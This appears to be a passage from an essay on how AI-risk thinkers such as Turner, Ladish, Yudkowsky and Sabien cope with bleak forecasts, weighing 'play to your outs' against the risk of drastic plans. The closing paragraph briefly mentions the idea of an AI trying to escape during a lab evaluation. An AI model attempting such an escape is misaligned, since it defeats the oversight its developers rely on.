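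Turner gave no numbers for his likelihood ratios about the giants and admitted that the ratios were "pretty unsharp". Such a large range of sizes within one species seemed rare to him. But it also seemed improbable that two species had evolved the same shape separately, and he thought creatures able to redesign their bodies would be unlikely to stop at two designs. If they were one species, he thought the most likely explanation was an extreme difference between the sexes, though something about it felt wrong. He was practicing his habit of asking how well each explanation predicts what he saw. We can't tell from this example whether the habit makes him more accurate, because the puzzle has no known solution. Turner also said that learning more fields lets him get sharper likelihood ratios from the same evidence, so the textbooks may matter more to his kind of strength than his post implies.

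The post drew only seven comments. In one, a reader warned about zeal, and after the puzzles the discussion turned to anthropics, the study of how our own existence biases what we observe. One commenter suggested that human intelligence might have been a one-in-a-quadrillion accident that would still look ordinary to the beings it produced, in which case advanced AI might be further off than people think. Another said they would be shocked if evolution couldn't produce a similar intelligence again, starting from wolves or crows. The commenter who made the suggestion later withdrew it.

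## The risks of playing to win, and other proposals

Only one comment under Turner's post dealt with its main advice. The commenter agreed with most of the post but warned that people eager to make an extraordinary effort and win might forget how little of the situation they can see. They trusted Turner to avoid this mistake, but not everyone who might follow him. The commenter had already raised the problem under Ladish's reply to Yudkowsky, where people argued about it at much greater length.

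### Playing to your outs

Ladish took his alternative to dignity from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An out is a draw that would still win a losing game, and a player who is far behind should plan around getting one. Suppose you will draw one more card before your opponent wins. Two of the 40 cards left in your deck would save you, but only if you attack now with all your creatures. Attacking gives you a 5% chance of winning, while keeping some creatures back for defense feels safer but guarantees a loss.

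Ladish wanted to keep Yudkowsky's strategy but change the mood. When he searched for "dying with dignity" online, the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives. He pictured such a patient as peaceful and no longer fighting, unlike a good Magic player, who stays careful and engaged until the game is over. He also defended hope, saying that thinking about a glorious future helps him get up in the morning and doesn't conflict with admitting that the odds are poor.

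Real life has no deck of cards to draw from, so Ladish expected people to spend much of their time looking for outs, such as new alignment ideas, very talented researchers, or policies that buy time. In the comments he admitted that he knew of no outs and was working on things that an out might require. This is close to Yudkowsky's advice to prepare for a miracle nobody can name, which supports Ladish's claim that the two strategies are the same.

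He also tried to distinguish playing to outs from assuming comfortable improbabilities. Any successful plan probably needs several things to go right, and he thought it legitimate to work on one while doubting that the others will happen.

### The outs nobody has noticed

The commenter Joe_Collman objected that people facing AI, unlike Magic players, don't know what their outs are. An apparent out may not be real, and the outs people can think of may be a small share of those that exist. Someone who plays only to the outs they can see may ruin other outs without noticing.

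People can make this mistake without ever telling themselves that nobody on Earth has a better idea. Someone who believes that humanity's last hope is to buy more time, and who sees only one way to do it, might just forget to ask others.

Suppose someone who sees no other out has a drastic plan with a 2% chance of saving humanity. If it fails, it halves whatever chance humanity would have had otherwise, perhaps by turning governments and AI companies against the researchers whose advice they would need. This person thinks the plan raises the chance of survival from 0% to 2%. But if the outs they haven't noticed add up to a 5% chance, the plan lowers it to about 4.5%. The plan helps only if the unnoticed outs total less than about 3.9%, and nobody can measure that. People may also overrate their own plans. If this one has only a 0.2% chance of working, it does harm if the unnoticed outs total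 more than about 0.4%.

Another commenter thought the slogan could mislead even people who had found their best out. In many games the worst win is better than the best loss, so a player can ignore everything except the chance of winning. Outside games, an act that raises the chance of survival by two percentage points might be worth a lot of pain, while the same act might not be worth it if it raised the chance by only 0.02 points. Someone following "play to your outs" would do it in both cases.

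Ladish answered that most crazy or violent plans are dumb and unlikely to work, and that his slogan was not permission to carry out bad ones. He was more worried that too few people were trying to make good plans. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of every plan failing had hurt their own motivation. Ladish didn't know how common this was.

The commenter replied that doing huge damage is much easier than solving alignment. They expected Ladish's post to help a large majority of its readers, but thought that a few readers could do enough harm to outweigh that benefit. If one reckless act undoes the progress made by a thousand helpers, the slogan does net harm once it leads to more than one such act per thousand helpers. Ladish called the concern legitimate, but said that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. His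 example was Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. This example offers limited comfort, because the attack killed more than a dozen people.

### How far honesty protects people

Turner tells his readers to be honest with themselves and to search only for plans that would win according to their best understanding of the problem. This protects well against comfortable improbabilities, since an honest person notices when a plan depends on three lucky assumptions. It protects less well against the drastic plan above, because the plan's author could be perfectly honest about the 2% and still be wrong about humanity's chances without the plan.

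A bleak forecast makes this worse, because the more sincerely people accept Turner's starting assumption, the better a desperate plan looks to them. People who think humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival will calculate that the plan raises it to about 2%, a twentyfold improvement.

Other parts of Turner's post offer more protection. He wants plans that would make him proud of himself, which rules out most atrocities for a decent person. He also wants to train researchers for many possible miracles, which leaves more ways to win than a single bet would. But he sets no explicit limit on what people may do to win, whereas dignity was meant partly to restrain desperate acts.

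In December 2025, a commenter asked Yudkowsky about drastic action. Yudkowsky answered that he couldn't simply tell the public he doesn't expect it to work, because hostile listeners would attack him for not saying that it would be wrong and illegal. Those listeners are partly right. A flat refusal to do terrible things is safer here than a calculation, because it doesn't depend on knowing how many outs are left.

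People can also do harm in ordinary ways. *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* warns that those who go to work in AI to help will, by default, work mainly on making it more capable. That should concern anyone who takes Turner's advice to master deep learning, because the companies building the most powerful systems want the same skill.

### Utopia, effort or sanity

AI_WAIFU, whose protest Turner quotes ("Fuck. That. Noise."), asks people to want the prize itself. AI_WAIFU wanted "a catgirl volcano lair", a joking name for a personal utopia, and doubted that they would fight nearly as hard for dignity. They also imagined the worlds in which humanity survives, and didn't want to look back from one of them and see that they had settled for less. Ruby's problem with regret as a motive was that extinction leaves nobody to look back. AI_WAIFU avoids this problem by considering only the worlds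 where somebody is left.

A commenter called Vaniver replied with a story about a person who decides early in life to build a time machine. The stakes are so high that they can't bring themselves to give up, even as they grow more pessimistic, so they keep making plans that work only if time travel is possible. They would do better to invent a flying car. The story is a fair warning against basing beliefs on how much is at stake. But it applies less well to Turner and AI_WAIFU, because their case has no equivalent of the flying car, a smaller success that would be nearly as good as survival.

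Duncan Sabien's *A Way To Be Okay* (2023) asks people to judge themselves by something they control. Sabien often told middle school students that it is a bad idea to let their victory conditions depend on what someone else thinks. A child who can't feel settled until their parents admit to mistreating them may wait forever if the parents are stubborn. Many of the students hadn't known they could choose a different condition. Sabien's own is to have done the best he could throughout, given what he had and where he was. He thinks it frighteningly likely that he will die before his child turns twelve and that nothing he tries will prevent it. He has grieved, but he doesn't feel broken, because he controls whether he tries.

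*Trying to Try* warned about this kind of standard, since people easily convince themselves that they have done their best. Sabien has a partial defense. He still very much wants to live and looks for opportunities to help, so survival remains his goal, and he uses effort only to judge himself. He also thinks that staking his identity on success would make him erratic, possibly depressed, and worse at helping. This standard works for people who grade themselves strictly, as Sabien trusts himself to do. People who tend to grade themselves leniently are probably safer with Turner's "win, or fail".

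Sabien adds a consolation that dignity points leave out. Girls in Afghanistan went to school during nearly two decades of American occupation, and the Taliban's return in 2021 didn't erase those years. Likewise, he wouldn't consider his life today wasted if everyone died tomorrow.

Sabien later partly retracted the essay. After a discussion with Logan Strohl and others, he wrote that he was "actually just wrong here" and that people should be potential "Knights of Infinite Resignation". The phrase comes from the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, whose knight gives up hope of having what he loves most but goes on loving it. Sabien had realized that when he finds a goal impossible, he looks for another way to serve the deeper value behind it, but this is little help to people who love something irreplaceable, such as a particular child.

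In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky no longer uses dignity points. He mentions dignity only to say that going insane over the end of the world is beneath his. Like Turner, he refuses to act out a tragedy, but he goes further and doesn't want to be the main character. He recalls someone who, years before deep learning, thought they were about to build a general AI. After talking to Yudkowsky, they began agonizing over how they had almost destroyed the world. They had been nowhere near success, but he rolled his eyes because they had found a new way to be the subject of the story.

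In the later post, Yudkowsky says his own feelings don't matter much to him compared with the fact that the world is ending. That doesn't fit well with the hundred personal dignity points he promised in 2022. It is also a mild rebuke to Turner, who writes a good deal about how strong and proud he wants to feel.

He also explains how he "decides" to stay sane. To get out of bed, he sometimes pictures himself getting up in a few moments and lets the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he doesn't have to fool himself about how likely he is to get up. He likewise refuses to picture himself doing anything stupid or dramatic as the end approaches. If other people can do this, it supports Turner's view that some feelings, or at least some of the behavior that comes with them, are actions.

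Kaj_Sotala asked for more than a list of things not to do. People whose sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on the world may not know how to respond sanely once they expect the world to end. The reply offered "Stay still, die quietly" as a base plan, better than going crazy, that people could follow until they thought of something better. Turner's post is more useful on this point because most of it is about what to do next.

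### Different people, different mistakes

Bensinger loved both Yudkowsky's post and AI_WAIFU's protest against it. He thought Yudkowsky was guarding against losing sight of reality and AI_WAIFU against losing motivation, and that people differ in which is the bigger risk for them. He was skeptical of advice in general and told readers to be very picky about the advice they accept. He thought some people need to stop their mood from tracking how grim the world is, while others need to let themselves feel emotions that match it. He saw some risk in taking either approach too far, especially for people who don't know about the other.

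Reactions to Yudkowsky's later post suggest that people do differ a lot. One commenter once asked a friend with anorexia whether she had considered not being anorexic. She hadn't, and two weeks later she thanked the commenter for helping to cure her. The commenter expected the same question to be profoundly unhelpful to more than 95% of people in her position. Another reader had trouble sleeping while reading *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, at bedtime. After their girlfriend suggested that the book might be the cause, the reader stopped and slept fine. The reader hadn't been acting out any drama, and deciding to be sane wouldn't have helped.

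Bensinger's advice to keep whatever works has a weakness. People can tell whether a framing gets them to work in the morning, but they can't easily tell whether it has made them overconfident, because overconfidence feels like being right.

A commenter under Ladish's post suggested using the two framings in sequence. They had gone through a period of mourning and acceptance, mostly in October 2017, and considered it important, but they didn't want to stay in that mindset while working. They expected many people who had already absorbed Yudkowsky's warnings to do better daily work by thinking about outs. This seems more promising than keeping one framing permanently, although it relies on people remembering the warnings years later.

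### Turner's later views

Turner's later estimates were far less bleak than the forecast he had assumed in 2022. In *A Simple Explanation of AGI Risk* (2025), notes from a talk at his old college that he posted as TurnTrout, he said his gut feeling was that the chance of extinction from AI was 10% or more. On whether humanity is doomed, he wrote, "Maybe, but probably not. But maybe." He didn't think getting an AI to prioritize the goals its makers intended was a hard computer science problem. He worried that safety methods might fail on systems smarter than people, that companies were racing, and that totalitarian regimes would use such systems.

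Turner began to doubt the usual arguments for doom in early 2022, around the time he replied to Yudkowsky. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he found too little evidence that future language models would threaten humanity's existence without someone directing them at large-scale tasks. Several of his own papers and posts on why AI systems might seek power had treated the reward used in training as the system's goal, and he now calls that wrong. His change of mind illustrates the commenter's point about seeing only a small part of the picture, because anyone who had taken drastic action in 2022 based on those arguments could not have undone it.

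Turner is still worried about AI. In an undated Future of Life Institute profile, *Alex Turner*, he said he thought AI would go very wrong by default but that there was still time to make it go right. But at a 10% chance of extinction, he no longer needs a way to stay motivated when the odds are hopeless.

In 2022 Turner wanted plans that would make him proud to belong to the community. He later built his own website and wrote that he no longer wanted to be on LessWrong, because the site and parts of the community around it fell short of his standards, including those for truth-seeking and charity. His website groups many of his older posts into series, but none of them includes his reply to Yudkowsky.

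### How people in the field feel now

Michelle Hutchinson described a wide range of feelings in an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026. One friend compared his life to crossing a very high glass bridge, where he mostly looks ahead but is sometimes overwhelmed by vertigo when he looks down. Another person was in a low mood for a couple of months when AI advanced faster than they had expected. A friend who thinks doom is likely and close keeps herself calm by holding to the mindset that "we will win". These are people Hutchinson knows, so we can't infer from their stories how common each reaction is.

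Her own fear is mostly for her son, who might not reach adulthood. It hit her hard when a friend's spouse was diagnosed with a condition that had a 1% chance of being fatal, and she isn't confident that humanity's chances with advanced AI are even that good. She worries that she will break if she looks too long at the future she expects. Ruby prefers to face such feelings. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, he quotes a letter from his wife to their baby daughter, which says that they may not be able to offer her a good world but hope to offer her a good childhood.

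Hutchinson tries to remember that her duty is helping to improve the world, "not feeling its sadness". She compares the risk to the sun, whose brightness people can measure with instruments without blinding themselves by looking at it. Her view is close to Turner's separation of feelings from beliefs, although she mainly wants permission not to dwell on the risk, while he wanted to feel awesome.

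Others find calm in the thought that death was always coming. *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* quotes Matthew Gray, who has multiple sclerosis and is a board member of the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure. Gray counts aging, multiple sclerosis and AI as his three terminal conditions, and he isn't very worried about the multiple sclerosis because he is pretty sure that AI will kill him first.

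Feelings can also lag far behind stated beliefs. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026), someone at an AI safety organization confesses that they used to put P(doom) at 5–15% without believing that anything really crazy would happen. They used to scoff at the idea that an AI might try to escape during a lab evaluation, but no longer do.
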